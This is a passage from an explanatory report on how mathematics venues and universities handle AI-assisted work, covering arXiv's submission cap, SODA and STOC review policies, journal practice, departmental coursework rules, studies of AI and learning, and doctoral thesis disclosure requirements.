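Submissions kept rising after the ban. On 1 October, Boboris (2026) announced in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that nobody may make more than two submissions to arXiv in a calendar month or have more than three active at a time. The limit applies in every subject. Boboris calls it "a stopgap" while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

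arXiv had received 20,569 submissions in September 2024, so the September 2026 figure was nearly double. It also meant almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. In the past, the time it takes to write a paper kept numbers down, and moderators used their discretion to restrain the few people who submitted far too many. Dietterich says that a fairly small share of authors now send in large numbers of low-quality papers, and that other people's papers can wait days or weeks as a result. Gault (2026), writing for 404 Media, reports arXiv's complaint about "thin" papers of narrow scope and "salami" papers, in which authors slice one study into several.

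The limit is meant to save moderators' time, so a rejected submission counts towards it, because somebody had to read it, but one that the author deletes before its announcement does not. A submission counts only towards the limit of the person who submits it, not those of the co-authors. Revised versions have a separate limit of one a week after the fifth.

Hardly any mathematician writes 24 papers a year, so the limit will rarely affect someone who works at the pace that was normal before language models. It can affect someone who wants to post a series of three papers together. It also makes arXiv impractical for mass releases. Five days after the limit took effect, OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts on GitHub; a single submitter would have needed 30 years to post them on arXiv.

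A limit on how many papers someone can post doesn't separate good papers from bad ones. A limit of two lets someone post two worthless papers and makes someone with three good ones hold one back. At best, it improves quality indirectly, because authors may pick their strongest work. Checking correctness might not be enough either. Torres (2026), in *No. 028* of The Hallway Track, relays a warning that the next paper mills in mathematics will produce correct proofs. Moderators would then have to decide whether a true theorem is worth anybody's attention, which is much harder than spotting nonsense.

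### Objections to the limit

Avasthi (2026), a supporter of preprints, objects that arXiv restricts everyone for a problem it blames on a small share of authors. She expects the limit to catch a laboratory with three papers ready after two years' work or a student posting the chapters of a thesis, while a paper mill gets round it by rotating submitters. The blogger telescoper (2026) likewise predicted that large collaborations would take turns submitting. This doesn't break the rule, since arXiv itself advises co-authors to coordinate who submits, but it helps a mathematician who writes alone much less.

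Avasthi also thinks it is wrong to count rejected papers, because one moderator's judgement can use up half of an author's monthly allowance. Cautious authors will hold back unusual work. She wants arXiv to use AI for moderation and to process papers faster if they link their claims to data, code and a record of what AI did. In mathematics the natural equivalent is a formal proof, which a machine can check without a volunteer, but this would speed up only the few papers that have one.

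More fundamentally, she disagrees about what a preprint server is for. She wants researchers to share small and unfinished results, and doesn't want arXiv to decide what is polished enough. Cutts replies, in effect, that publishing more isn't the same as learning more, and that a forced delay may make people think about what is worth sending. Cutts's view fits the customs of mathematics, whose codes discourage people from announcing a theorem before they can supply the details. But "thin" is a poor test of value, since a half-page counterexample can save a colleague a year of work.

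Submissions to arXiv kept rising in the first month of its author cap. It received a record 42,152 in October, 4.4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Submissions had grown by about 5% a month between March, when the monthly total first passed 30,000, and September, so October seems to continue that trend.

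One month is little evidence, and total submissions are only a rough measure of the limit's success. The limit could have reduced the number of papers from the heaviest submitters while everyone else sent more. If so, other authors' papers should spend less time in the queue, and arXiv could publish the waiting times. But a personal limit can do little about general growth, as the total also shows. If 30,000 people each submitted two papers a month, arXiv would receive 60,000 without anyone breaking the rule.

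Mathematics accounts for roughly a sixth of all submissions, or about 5,800 papers a month between March and August, based on the count by Jin and colleagues. The category for AI has grown fastest, increasing more than sixfold in two years. In mathematics, the number of authors who report using a model has risen quickly. Abrishami's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, puts the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use at 4% in April 2026 and 25% in August. That month, 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Jin and colleagues found substantive use in more than twice that share, presumably because they set a lower threshold. Neither figure measures the quality of the papers.

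### SODA 2027

Researchers in theoretical computer science, a field close to mathematics, publish mainly at conferences. A conference committee has to judge all the submissions by a fixed date, so a surge in papers causes problems sooner there than at a journal. Kretschmer, who served on the committee for SODA 2027, says the conference received about 50% more papers than expected. Its deadline coincided with the public release of GPT-5.6.

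Kretschmer had 42 papers to review and judged at least 12 to be low-quality work that relied heavily on AI. Six were so obviously bad that he didn't send them to outside experts. The other six took more effort, and at least one fooled the experts who saw it.

In one case, the authors confirmed in their reply to the reviews that models had written the entire paper and that they had never read it themselves. They were testing whether such papers could get past human referees, and they intended to train their paper-generating model on the referees' comments. As far as Kretschmer knows, nobody had asked the referees for permission, and the referees had given their time to help a colleague improve a paper.

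Authors who broke SODA's disclosure rule rarely faced any discipline. Kretschmer blames vague wording, but that is probably not the only reason. A reviewer can reject a paper for poor quality in much less time than it takes to prove that its authors concealed something. The submissions were also anonymous, so Kretschmer couldn't tell who was responsible. He suspects a mixture of cranks, irresponsible researchers and AI companies that want to show off their models.

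This is one committee member's account, and he decided for himself which papers were AI-heavy. A colleague with a different 42 papers might easily have counted eight or sixteen instead of 12. If submissions rose by 50%, a third of them were extra, which is close to his 12 out of 42, or 29%. Bad AI papers could therefore account for most of the increase, as Kretschmer suggests, but so could a mixture of good and bad ones.

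### How STOC responded

STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* confirms the growth at SODA and gives figures for other conferences, but it doesn't estimate how many of the papers were poor.

| Venue | Earlier submissions | Latest submissions | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, September 2024 and 2026 | 20,569 | 40,363 | 96% |
| SODA 2026 and 2027 | Not given | Not given | 50% |
| ITCS 2026 and 2027 (theoretical computer science) | Not given | Not given | 66% |
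| ICLR 2026 and 2027 (machine learning) | 20,000 | 60,000 | 200% |
| STOC 2026 and 2027 | About 800 | 1,665 | About 108% |

STOC's 99-member committee voted for several changes as experiments. No one may be an author of more than five submissions. Authors must give their names, partly because they should be willing to stand behind their work. All submissions are public, which allows reviewers to use models without breaching confidentiality. Authors must disclose substantive AI use, and the committee suggests including an "AI methodology" paragraph even if they used none. The committee may reject a paper without full review if the writing is too opaque, so that referees don't have to search for the main idea.

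The most original requirement is a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author explains the paper. Reviewers can watch it when they suspect that the authors don't understand their submission. Mathematicians care about that understanding, and the video comes closer to testing it than any AI-use statement does. The SODA authors who had never read their paper would have had to read it, or at least read out a script. A determined cheat might still get through with a good script from a model, since reviewers can't ask questions during a video. A ten-minute live call would be a better test, but the committee could only make such calls for a few doubtful papers.

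These measures did not keep the number of submissions down. STOC lists 1,665, while the committee had expected between 1,200 and 1,600, or perhaps many more without the new rules. The limit of five papers affects few authors, as does arXiv's limit of two a month. If three committee members read each paper, each member has about 50 to read. Watching every video once would take the committee between 550 and 830 hours in total, so reviewers will presumably watch them selectively.

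Under the first version of STOC's rules, a penalty from arXiv could also have affected submissions to STOC, because authors had to post every submission on arXiv before the deadline. An author serving a year's ban from arXiv would have been unable to comply and would have had to ask the chair for an exception. An author with five papers would have needed co-authors, or several months, to stay within arXiv's limit. Under the later explanation, the organisers publish the submissions themselves, which avoids both problems.

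### Journals

Mathematics journals mostly enforce their rules in private. An editor who suspects that an author has hidden the use of a model in a proof can ask for an explanation, or for the author's logs if the publisher is Elsevier, and can reject the paper if the answer is poor. The author may then send it to another journal, whose editor won't necessarily hear what happened. STOC partly addresses this by letting its committee consult journal editors and other conference chairs about controversial matters, such as a paper under review in two places. Because rejections are confidential, outsiders can't count how many involved AI. The events at SODA are public only because a committee member wrote an essay about them.

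Peer review doesn't reliably catch even the crude faults for which arXiv bans people. Some of the fabricated references in the Lancet study were in papers that referees had already approved. Acceptance by a journal is therefore weaker evidence of an author's care than arXiv's rule for suspended authors implies, particularly if the referee looked only at the mathematics.

After publication, the right remedy depends on what is wrong. If the main theorem is false and the authors can't repair the proof, a journal has the same reason to retract the paper whether a person or a model made the mistake. If the theorem is true but the authors left out an AI-use statement, a published correction describing the model's part would be more sensible than a retraction, which would cast doubt on a sound result that other papers may rely on. If the authors deliberately concealed their use of the model, the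 editor could still refuse to consider their work for a year or two.

Paper mills require a broader response than correcting individual papers. *How to Fight Fraudulent Publishing in the Mathematical Sciences* (Agricola, Heller and colleagues, 2025) sets out joint recommendations from the International Mathematical Union and the International Council for Industrial and Applied Mathematics. The leadership of both bodies endorsed them in mid-2025. But neither body employs the people who write fraudulent papers or runs most of the journals that publish them. Universities can discipline their own staff, which is why arXiv refers the worst cases of false authorship to the author's institution.

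## What may students use in mathematics coursework and examinations?

Journals will often consider a theorem that a model proved if a person has checked it and disclosed the model's part, but most mathematics departments don't allow this for homework. Departments largely agree that students shouldn't hand in a model's solution as their own, but they disagree about whether students may use a model for hints and corrections, and about whether to keep a rule that nobody can enforce when students work at home.

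### Why mathematics is a hard case

In 2023 the mathematics department at the London School of Economics (LSE) told students that using ChatGPT wouldn't help them, because its answers to the department's exercises "would typically be given failing grades" (*Departmental Use of generative AI and related tools Statement*, 2023). By October 2025 the department had dropped that argument. Its *Statement on Plagiarism and use of Generative AI* (2025) explains that lecturers who tried to set only assignments that a model couldn't do would have no time for anything else.

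A typical first-year exercise is to show that a sequence can't have two different limits. Suppose $a_n$ tends to both $a$ and $b$, with $a \neq b$, and let $\varepsilon = |a-b|/2$. For large $n$, the term $a_n$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of both limits, so

$$|a-b| \le |a-a_n| + |a_n-b| < 2\varepsilon = |a-b|,$$

which is impossible. Most correct solutions look like this, whether they come from a student, a textbook or a model. Someone marking an essay can notice a sudden change of voice, but this proof is a few lines of symbols. The only hard part is choosing $\varepsilon$, and nobody can tell from the finished proof who chose it.

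The Institute of Mathematics and its Applications (IMA) and two other British societies raised a related problem in their *Statement on Methods of Assessment in the Mathematical Sciences* (2025). A language model typically words its answer differently each time, so software that looks for copied text finds no match, and the argument is too standard to look suspicious.

Homework is also meant as practice, and fixing one false step in a proof may be the whole exercise, which makes it hard to separate acceptable help from cheating. Radboud University's *Guidelines for use of generative AI for the BSc and MSc Mathematics* (2025), from the Netherlands, allow students to have a model correct their grammar, but not to give it a wrong or incomplete proof, ask it to correct the argument and submit the result. The department's reason is that students are there to learn to work out a correct proof,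 not to learn grammar.

LSE also argues that graduates must be able to step in because models often fail on genuinely new problems. This was reasonable in October 2025, but it now looks weak because models have since settled major research conjectures. The department's other argument is that a degree certifies that the graduate personally understands the material. This has held up better, since an employer or a doctoral programme may care about that understanding however good the models become.

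### Six departments

Policies from six departments in four countries vary considerably. At the University of New South Wales in Sydney, *Important information for Mathematics and Statistics students* prohibits students from using generative AI unless the individual task allows it. The *AI policy* at Swarthmore, a liberal arts college in the United States, tells students to assume that they can't hand in work that AI generated in whole or in part unless the instructor has explicitly agreed.

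The Oxford Mathematical Institute's *Policy for students on the use of generative artificial intelligence* (2025) covers projects and dissertations in taught degrees. For everything else that students submit there, unauthorised use is prohibited by default. By contrast, the University of Sydney's *Using artificial intelligence tools responsibly*, updated on 26 November 2026, allows students to use AI in any unsupervised task if they acknowledge it.

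| Department | Not allowed | Allowed if reported | No report needed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSE (UK) | AI in work that counts towards the mark, by default | AI in practice work | No AI use, by default | Department; lecturers can make exceptions |
| Oxford Mathematical Institute (UK), projects | AI-written sections and plots; direct use of a model's interpretation of mathematics | Literature search, ideas, feedback, code, grammar | No AI use | Department, under university policy |
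| Radboud University (Netherlands) | Solving or repairing homework; code where coding is the main task | Literature search, templates, language correction | No AI use | Department; lecturers set course rules |
| UNSW (Australia) | All AI help, by default | Whatever the task permits | Depends on the task | Lecturer, task by task |
| Swarthmore (US) | Work generated by AI, by default | Depends on the instructor | Depends on the instructor | Instructor |
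| University of Sydney (Australia) | AI in supervised tasks, by default | AI in unsupervised tasks | Basic spelling and grammar tools | University; lecturers choose the tasks |

At one of the two Australian universities, a first-year student can use a model on a mathematics assignment and say so. Doing the same without permission at the other, which is in the same city, can lead to failing the course, suspension or exclusion.

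The rules usually come from more than one source. The University of Oxford's *AI use in summative assessment* (2025) requires every assessment to come with a clear explanation of permitted and forbidden help, and Oxford's mathematicians then supply the details for mathematics projects. Swarthmore's mathematics department warns students not to assume that what one course allows is acceptable in another. A student who takes four courses may therefore have to learn four sets of rules. This is inconvenient but not unreasonable, since a programming course and a course on proofs teach different skills.

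LSE's mathematics department bans AI in summative work, which counts towards the final mark, and allows it with a declaration in formative work, which doesn't. It has no general rule for the most typical kind of mathematics homework, weekly problem sheets that count for a small part of the mark. The department calls these continuous assessment, a mixture of summative and formative work, and tells students to ask the lecturer.

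The departments also ask for different amounts of detail. At Radboud, one sentence naming the language tool is enough for a thesis. Oxford asks for the model, its version and an account of how the student worked with it, but not every prompt. For practice work at LSE, students write a short description themselves and add a link to the saved chat. The chat gives a lecturer much more information, because it shows whether the student asked what a definition meant or pasted in the exercise.

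Under an unusual LSE rule, students who break the ban but declare the model's help when they submit haven't committed plagiarism. The marker assesses the rest of the work, but students can't expect a high mark if the model supplied the skill that the task was testing. This gives students a reason to declare the help, with little downside for the department.

Supervised written examinations cause less disagreement. UNSW bases 50 to 60% of the mark in most mathematics courses on a final examination, and most assessments that count towards the mark at LSE are examinations. The IMA and its partner societies want universities to keep supervised, closed-book examinations as an option, though they also encourage a variety of assessment methods. They say take-home examinations still cause particular problems.

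### Bans, scales and lanes

A ban forbids AI in all assessed work unless somebody grants an exception. A graded scale sets several levels of permitted use, and the lecturer picks one for each task. LSE's *School position on generative AI* has three levels: no authorised use, limited use and full use. Middlesex University's *Generative AI in Learning, Teaching and Assessment* (2026) uses traffic-light colours, with red for no AI use and amber for use within limits the lecturer sets. UNSW also has levels of permitted assistance, so its mathematics school's ban is a default within a graded scale.

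General scales don't specify what counts as limited use when the task is a proof. The Joint Mathematical Council's *Mathematics Checklist for AI Usage in Assessment* (2025) is an attempt to do so for British departments. It lists uses that support reflection and presentation but leave the solutions to the student. Lecturers can paste the items that suit a task into its instructions. The council hosts the checklist beside an article by Michael Grove (2025), a professor of mathematics at Birmingham.

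The University of Sydney's "two-lane" design divides assessments by whether they are supervised. Lane 1 covers secured assessments, such as examinations, tests and interviews, which staff supervise so that they can control which tools students use. Lane 2 covers open assessments, which students do unsupervised. Under the university's *The Sydney Assessment Framework*, staff cannot ban, restrict or control generative AI in open work, so a lecturer who wants to test what students can do without a model must supervise them.

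The design took effect for all assessments in the second semester of 2025, but the University of Sydney's *Teaching and Learning Response to Artificial Intelligence* allows two or three years for whole degrees to adopt it, starting with the final year. The university wants secured tasks at important points in a degree, and some courses may have none.

First-year mathematics has plenty. The University of Sydney's *MATH1061* (2026), the outline for a course on calculus and linear algebra, specifies these weights:

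| Task | Weight | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Final examination | 60% | Prohibited |
| In-person quiz | 15% | Prohibited |
| Two written assignments | 15% | Allowed |
| Weekly online quizzes | 8% | Allowed |
| Contribution to tutorials | 2% | Allowed |

A student's examination mark replaces their quiz mark if it is higher. The examination can therefore count for up to 83% of the course mark, so a student who struggles in the first few weeks has less reason to use a model. According to the outline, doing their own work is better for students' learning, even where the rules allow AI.

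### Does using AI help students learn mathematics?

The best-known experiment is by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2025. Nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey took part in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, they came from about 50 classes in the ninth to eleventh grades and had four 90-minute sessions.

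One group practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, the same model with instructions designed to protect learning. A control group had no AI. The researchers then tested everyone without the tools.

| Group | Practice grades, compared with no AI | Later grades without AI, compared with never having it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
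| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | Most of the harm disappeared |

Bastani and colleagues conclude that students with GPT Base used it as a "crutch". Their practice results were therefore a poor guide to what they had learnt. Knowledge at Wharton, published by the business school where some of the researchers work, adds that students who used AI, including high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning. A student may therefore not notice the harm until the examination.

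Both tools ran on GPT-4, which is far weaker than current models. Newer models make fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so their explanations should be better, but they can also do more of the student's work.

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked at what students do when nobody assigns them a tool. They used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot in seconds, with graph problems, which require students to read a plot and move things around on the screen. If students were using chatbots, their time on word problems should have fallen relative to their time on graph problems after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

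Over eleven quarters, the relative fall was 26.9% for college students, 31.3% for high-school students and 9% for middle-school students. There was no detectable change among ten-year-olds, who have less freedom to use a chatbot. On a college placement test, the time gap also appeared when students worked unsupervised, but not when they were supervised.

The researchers then examined 6,698 answers, given in supervised placement tests, to questions the platform had assigned at random. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so a student who used to get 80% right had odds of 4 to 1. A 25% cut makes that 3 to 1, or 75% right. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* describes the supervised result as a fall from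 80% to 60%, which would be a much larger drop in the odds.

This is strong evidence that students changed how they work, but weaker evidence of how much they lost. The uncertainty range for the 25% figure is 2% to 44%. Nobody observed students using AI, and the practice and test data come from different groups of students. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS and might benefit if teachers came to distrust chatbots. Still, it is hard to think of another cause that would make students worse at word problems when supervised and better at them when unsupervised. Rismanchian and colleagues also cite three randomised experiments by Liu and others from 2026, in which people did better in mathematics and reading with AI, but then gave up sooner and did worse without it.

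Research on planned lessons is more encouraging. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) combines the results of experiments on AI and mathematics learning in an analysis updated every two months. Across the 37 studies and 6,061 participants in the November version, the average gain was 0.52 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student with AI would score higher than about 70% of those without it.

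The gain depends heavily on the teacher's role. It was 0.68 when AI supplemented ordinary teaching, 0.21 when neither group had a teacher, and 0.09 when AI replaced the teacher. These figures come from different studies, so other differences between the lessons could explain part of the gap. The quality of the research is also uneven. Strohmaier and colleagues removed one study from this version because it used another team's data without proper acknowledgement, and they note that a journal retracted a highly cited earlier synthesis in April.

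These findings are compatible with the ALEKS results. Most of the 37 studies test planned lessons with a teacher present, while a homework rule concerns students working alone to a deadline. Strohmaier and colleagues report small gains in the situations without a teacher, which are the closest to homework.

Results from other subjects may not carry over to mathematics. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that access to AI improved learning in assignments that required people to read and write about unfamiliar material. People with access spent the same total time but moved some of it from writing to reading and searching. On a mathematics problem sheet, the work a model takes over is usually what students are supposed to practise.

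A tool could instead be built around the student's own attempt. *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) describes a system for an undergraduate discrete mathematics course that combines a chatbot with a separate proof reviewer. The reviewer comments on particular places in a student's proof. Unlike a chatbot, which students can ask for a proof straight away, the reviewer can help only after they have tried the problem.

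### One analysis course under three designs

Suppose a first-year analysis course has 200 students. Ten weekly problem sheets count for 20% of the mark, and a supervised examination counts for 80%. If a marker spends ten minutes on each submitted sheet, marking all 2,000 takes about 333 hours.

Ana pastes every sheet into a model. She gets 95% on the sheets and 45% in supervised work. Ben does the sheets alone and gets 65% on them and 50% in supervised work. Under a ban that Ana breaks without anyone noticing, their marks are

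$$0.2 \times 95 + 0.8 \times 45 = 55 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.2 \times 65 + 0.8 \times 50 = 53.$$

Ana finishes ahead of Ben, although he knows more analysis. The department could interview some students about their solutions, as LSE reserves the right to do. If two lecturers together interviewed 20 students for 15 minutes each, they would spend ten hours between them, much less time than the marking takes.

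With a graded scale, the lecturer might let students ask for explanations and hints but not solutions. One question asks them to show that $f(x) = x^2$ is not uniformly continuous on the real line. Uniform continuity would mean that points within some fixed distance of each other always have values that are close, wherever the points are. Ben gets stuck and asks a model for a hint. It suggests comparing $n$ with $n + 1/n$. These points get as close as one likes when $n$ is large, but

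$$\left(n + \frac{1}{n}\right)^2 - n^2 = 2 + \frac{1}{n^2} > 2,$$

so the values stay apart. Ben has followed the rule, yet the hint contained the only idea in the proof. His AI-use statement might read:

> I asked Model X, free version, for a hint on Question 3 on 14 October. It suggested comparing n with n + 1/n. I did the calculation and wrote the proof myself. I used no AI on the other questions.

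The marker then has to decide how many marks to give Ben's answer. If markers spend one minute on each statement, the course needs another 33 hours of marking, and reading whole chats would take much longer. Ana can write that she used no AI and keep her mark of 55.

In the two-lane version, suppose the lecturer gives 5% for a serious attempt at every sheet and moves the other 15% to three supervised quizzes. Ana now gets 47.75 and Ben 52.5, so if the pass mark is 50, only Ben passes.

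| | Ban | Graded scale | Two lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks for unsupervised work | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Ana's final mark | 55, if nobody notices | 55, if she lies | 47.75 |
| Ben's final mark | 53 | 53, if the hint costs him nothing | 52.5 |
| Staff time, apart from the examination | 333 hours, plus any interviews | About 367 hours | About 100 hours, or 400 with full marking |
| What students declare | Any help they used despite the ban | Tool, question and kind of help | Tool and how they used it |

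The 100 hours include one minute to check each sheet, five minutes to mark each quiz, and 16 hours to supervise eight groups through three 40-minute quizzes. The department saves time by no longer marking proofs in full, so students lose comments on where their arguments went wrong. If the department keeps those comments, the two-lane design takes more time than any other, at about 400 hours.

Sydney's MATH1061 is more lenient than the original analysis course. A student with full marks on all unsupervised work has 25 points and needs only 25 of the 75 supervised points to reach the university's pass mark of 50. That is a third of the supervised marks, whereas a student with perfect problem sheets in the analysis course needs 37.5% in the examination. Students must sit the MATH1061 examination, but the outline sets no minimum mark for it. Dividing tasks into two lanes therefore doesn't guarantee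 that students must do well under supervision to pass. That also depends on the weights, and a minimum examination mark would be a simple safeguard.

### The case for each design

A ban is short and easy to understand, and many students will follow it because they want to learn or don't want to cheat. New students also learn from it that the struggle is the purpose of the exercise, which they may not realise when a model can finish the sheet in a minute. But a ban rewards people who ignore it, as it rewards Ana. That is tolerable when the sheets carry 5% of the mark, but much less so at 20%.

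A graded scale suits work in which some AI use is part of the skill. In a modelling project, a student who can get correct code from a language model and test it has learnt something useful. LSE says it may sometimes set tasks in which students use a model and must recognise when the output is wrong. The levels are harder to define for ordinary proof exercises. Monash University's *Approaching mathematical problems with AI* suggests asking a model "Where did my working first go wrong?" This seems like good study advice, but a student at Radboud who followed it on a homework problem and then handed in the repaired proof would be close to the example the department forbids.

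The two-lane design makes students' marks depend less on their honesty, because a lecturer doesn't have to guess who wrote a supervised answer. But University of Sydney staff don't recommend securing every assessment, because supervised tasks cost more and take more work, according to the university's slides on the subject. Supervisors have to watch for smart glasses, rings and earpieces as well as phones. LSE is also encouraging departments to observe more of their assessments, but it warned them in its 2025–26 guidance that there was limited room for extra closed-book examinations.

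Disabled students can be disadvantaged under any of the three. A ban may cover software that a student needs to read or write mathematics, if the software contains generative AI. Middlesex exempts assistive technology from its red category when a student has it as a reasonable adjustment, and the University of Reading's *AI in Assessment & Feedback* tells staff to explain permitted assistive tools separately. Mathematics departments with a blanket ban should copy these exceptions. More supervised work causes a different problem, because a student who writes slowly or can't concentrate in a crowded room needs extra time or a separate room for each quiz.

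Unequal access to paid models matters most where AI is allowed, because a subscription gives no advantage under a ban that everyone obeys. The IMA and its partners point out that students also differ in how confident they are about using the tools responsibly. Radboud doesn't let lecturers make students open an account with a service for which the university has no licence. Sydney tells its lecturers never to require paid tools. It already gives students Microsoft Copilot and will add free access to ChatGPT Edu in the first semester of 2027. Students can still pay for something better, but a free model is probably good enough for standard first-year exercises that the difference will be small.

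For a first-year analysis course, the best choice is probably a few supervised quizzes, plus problem sheets that carry very few marks and get written comments if the department can afford them. Students then gain few marks by copying from a model, and doing the sheets themselves gives them practice for the quizzes. The main risk is that they stop doing the sheets because so few marks depend on them. A lecturer could reduce this risk by taking one question in each quiz almost unchanged from the sheets.

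## What rules apply to doctoral students and their supervisors?

A doctoral thesis in mathematics must contain new results, as a research paper does, but it must also show that its author can do research independently. Simon Fraser University in Canada describes a thesis as work that demonstrates mastery of a field and, for a doctorate, advances knowledge in it. A language model can now produce a new theorem for a student who hasn't mastered the field. A journal can still publish the theorem if somebody has checked the proof, but a university that awards a degree for it certifies an ability the student may not have.

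Departments can use supervised examinations in coursework, but they cannot monitor several years of research in the same way. Doctoral rules therefore rely on the supervisor, a written statement of AI use, and an oral examination of the finished thesis.

### What supervisors ask of their students

In *Statement on AI usage for PhD students*, Manuel Rivera (2026) requires his doctoral students at Purdue University, and graduate students who take a reading course with him, to tell him whether and how they use AI in their studies and research. They can do this at a meeting or in any write-up they send him. He strongly recommends limiting AI use but doesn't forbid it.

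Some of Rivera's reasons apply to any mathematician. Models produce unsound arguments, and their unreliable references can lead to unconscious plagiarism. His main reason is specific to students, who he thinks learn to judge mathematics by struggling with problems, enduring confusion and following dead ends. A student who skips this will be less able to judge a model's output later. For the same reason, he suggests thinking about a question before looking it up in a book or asking a colleague.

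He also promises to question students until he is sure they understand every claim "down to first principles". This makes his rule stronger than a statement in a finished thesis, because he can hear within weeks about a lemma that came from a model and check whether the student understands it. But his students know he disapproves of heavy use, so some may understate how much they use models.

In *How to welcome LLM use into student research mentorship*, Joshua Siktar (2026) of Texas A&M University wants students to document everything from the start. He points out that if a student and supervisor publish together and the student fails to disclose a model's help out of ignorance, both are in trouble. He advises students to stop after each step of a model's solution and ask what should come next. He also advises them to copy out by hand any part they want to use, which helps them catch mistakes.

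Pavel Etingof's *Use of AI in mathematical research* (2026), a guide written in May for young mathematicians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is more encouraging. His main condition is that they can explain everything in their write-up on the spot. He advises against using a model for exercises set by an adviser, and compares doing so to training for a marathon on a motorcycle. In research, though, a model can make it worthwhile to work out an example that would otherwise have taken too long. Etingof also warned that models were not so good at really original mathematics. Results since May have made that warning outdated, but students still have to be able to explain their work, however good the models become.

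### The geometers' recommendations

In Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (19 October 2026), a group of symplectic geometers set out duties for both. They say mathematicians must decide which questions are important and remain the only judges of whether a result is interesting. Etingof suggests asking a model for research questions but tells students to consult an adviser before attempting any, so he and the geometers largely agree that mathematicians should make these judgments.

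Students must check every step of a proof obtained with a model's help, and they alone are responsible for its correctness. They should keep the prompts and answers, perhaps in a "lab notebook", and declare any mathematical use of a model in their thesis and papers. These recommendations don't cover editorial or bibliographical help.

Supervisors should neither forbid AI outright nor force students to use it. They should make reasonable efforts to provide the tools, partly to be fair to all students, though the geometers want institutions to pay. They should agree with each student at the start how to document AI use, make sure the student still learns the techniques of the field, and talk to the student often enough that she isn't left alone with a model.

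Supervisors should also check whether AI could quickly solve a proposed thesis problem, just as they check the recent literature. This is harder than a literature search, because a problem that no model can solve in a student's first year may be solvable in an afternoon by her third year. The geometers expect thesis topics to become more open-ended. This should help, because a student can change direction within a broad topic without starting again.

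They also expect examiners to demand more independence, creativity and breadth from students because AI can help with the technical work. That seems fair to a student who used the help but harsh on one who declined it. The geometers tell students that ignoring AI "is not an option". Alfes and colleagues partly disagree, since they want no researcher to be worse off just for refusing to use a particular system.

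### What universities require in a thesis

The University of Toronto's *Guidance on the Appropriate Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Graduate Theses* requires students to get written approval from their supervisor and supervisory committee before using generative AI in their research or writing. A University of Toronto task force (2025) repeated the rule in a report on graduate education. Simon Fraser University also expects written approval of specific uses, and tells students that this approval can help protect them if an examiner later questions their integrity.

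Under the University of Auckland's *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Doctoral Research Guidelines*, which took effect on 1 September 2026, the supervisory team should explicitly approve any intended use and record the agreement in minutes or emails. Advance approval works well for planned tasks, such as writing code for an experiment, but less well for proofs, because a student who is stuck may not know in advance what she will ask a model. A supervisor could approve broad kinds of use, such as looking for counterexamples, and review the list every few months.

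The University of Oxford's *Generative AI Use for PGR Summative Assessment*, which covers postgraduate research students, requires an AI-use statement in every thesis submitted from the summer term of 2026. The statement goes immediately after the abstract and gives each tool's name, version and publisher, and what the student used it for. Students needn't declare using AI for background research, translation or local corrections to grammar. Oxford doesn't ask for advance approval of the uses it lists as permissible.

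Université Laval's *Mandatory disclosure on the use of generative AI* (2026) requires students at the Quebec university to include a statement even if they used no AI, and the university delays a thesis without one. Laval wants examiners to be able to judge how original the student's contribution is. The University of Auckland's *Candidate Declaration on GenAI Use* (2026) has an option for candidates who used AI only to improve spelling, punctuation and grammar. Candidates sign a declaration twice, at the review of their full thesis proposal and at submission. McGill University's *Use of Generative AI for research* (2026) only recommends a statement. Where a statement is compulsory, as at the *Annals*, a student can't hide a model's proof by saying nothing.

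Several universities have more precise rules for a thesis's prose than for its mathematics. The University of Bristol's *Guidance for PGR students on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) tools* bars any AI-written text from a thesis, because the degree tests whether students can write about research in their own words. Students may ask a model which sentences are unclear, but not how to rewrite them. The University of Alabama (2025) permits AI for research, computation and editing, but not for writing whole paragraphs.

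Bristol's list of unacceptable prompts includes a request for a full proof in LaTeX, the typesetting language used in mathematics. Bristol rejects it because "the proof is the intellectual contribution". Oxford has published four sample statements, and the one for pure mathematics includes the sentence "No proof in the thesis was generated by AI." The fictional student in that statement also reports that a model suggested a broad class of examples, which led to the constructions in Section 5.3, and that a dated record is available to the examiners. This is a good way to report an idea, but none of the four statements covers a student who took a proof from a model.

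### When a chapter is also a paper

Thesis chapters often appear in journals, whose rules can be looser or stricter than the university's. The *Annals of Mathematics* would consider a proof from a model if the author disclosed its origin, but Bristol would probably object to the same proof in a thesis. Elsevier lets authors use a model to restructure their sentences if they disclose it, but a Bristol student can't use the restructured sentences in her thesis. The London Mathematical Society expects authors to declare using a model for background research, which Oxford exempts from declaration. A student who keeps only the records her university asks for may therefore be unable to write a journal's disclosure statement later.

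Some of this difference makes sense, because a journal doesn't have to decide whether the author deserves a degree. But when a chapter comes from a joint paper, the student also needs to find out what her co-authors asked a model to do. Laval's statement is in addition to the declaration it already requires for a thesis that includes an article.

### A lemma from a model

Suppose a model proves Lemma 3.2, the main lemma of Clara's third chapter. A real one might take pages, so a classical result can stand in for it here. Let $f$ be a function from the real numbers to the real numbers that at least halves every distance:

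$$|f(x)-f(y)| \le \tfrac{1}{2}|x-y|.$$

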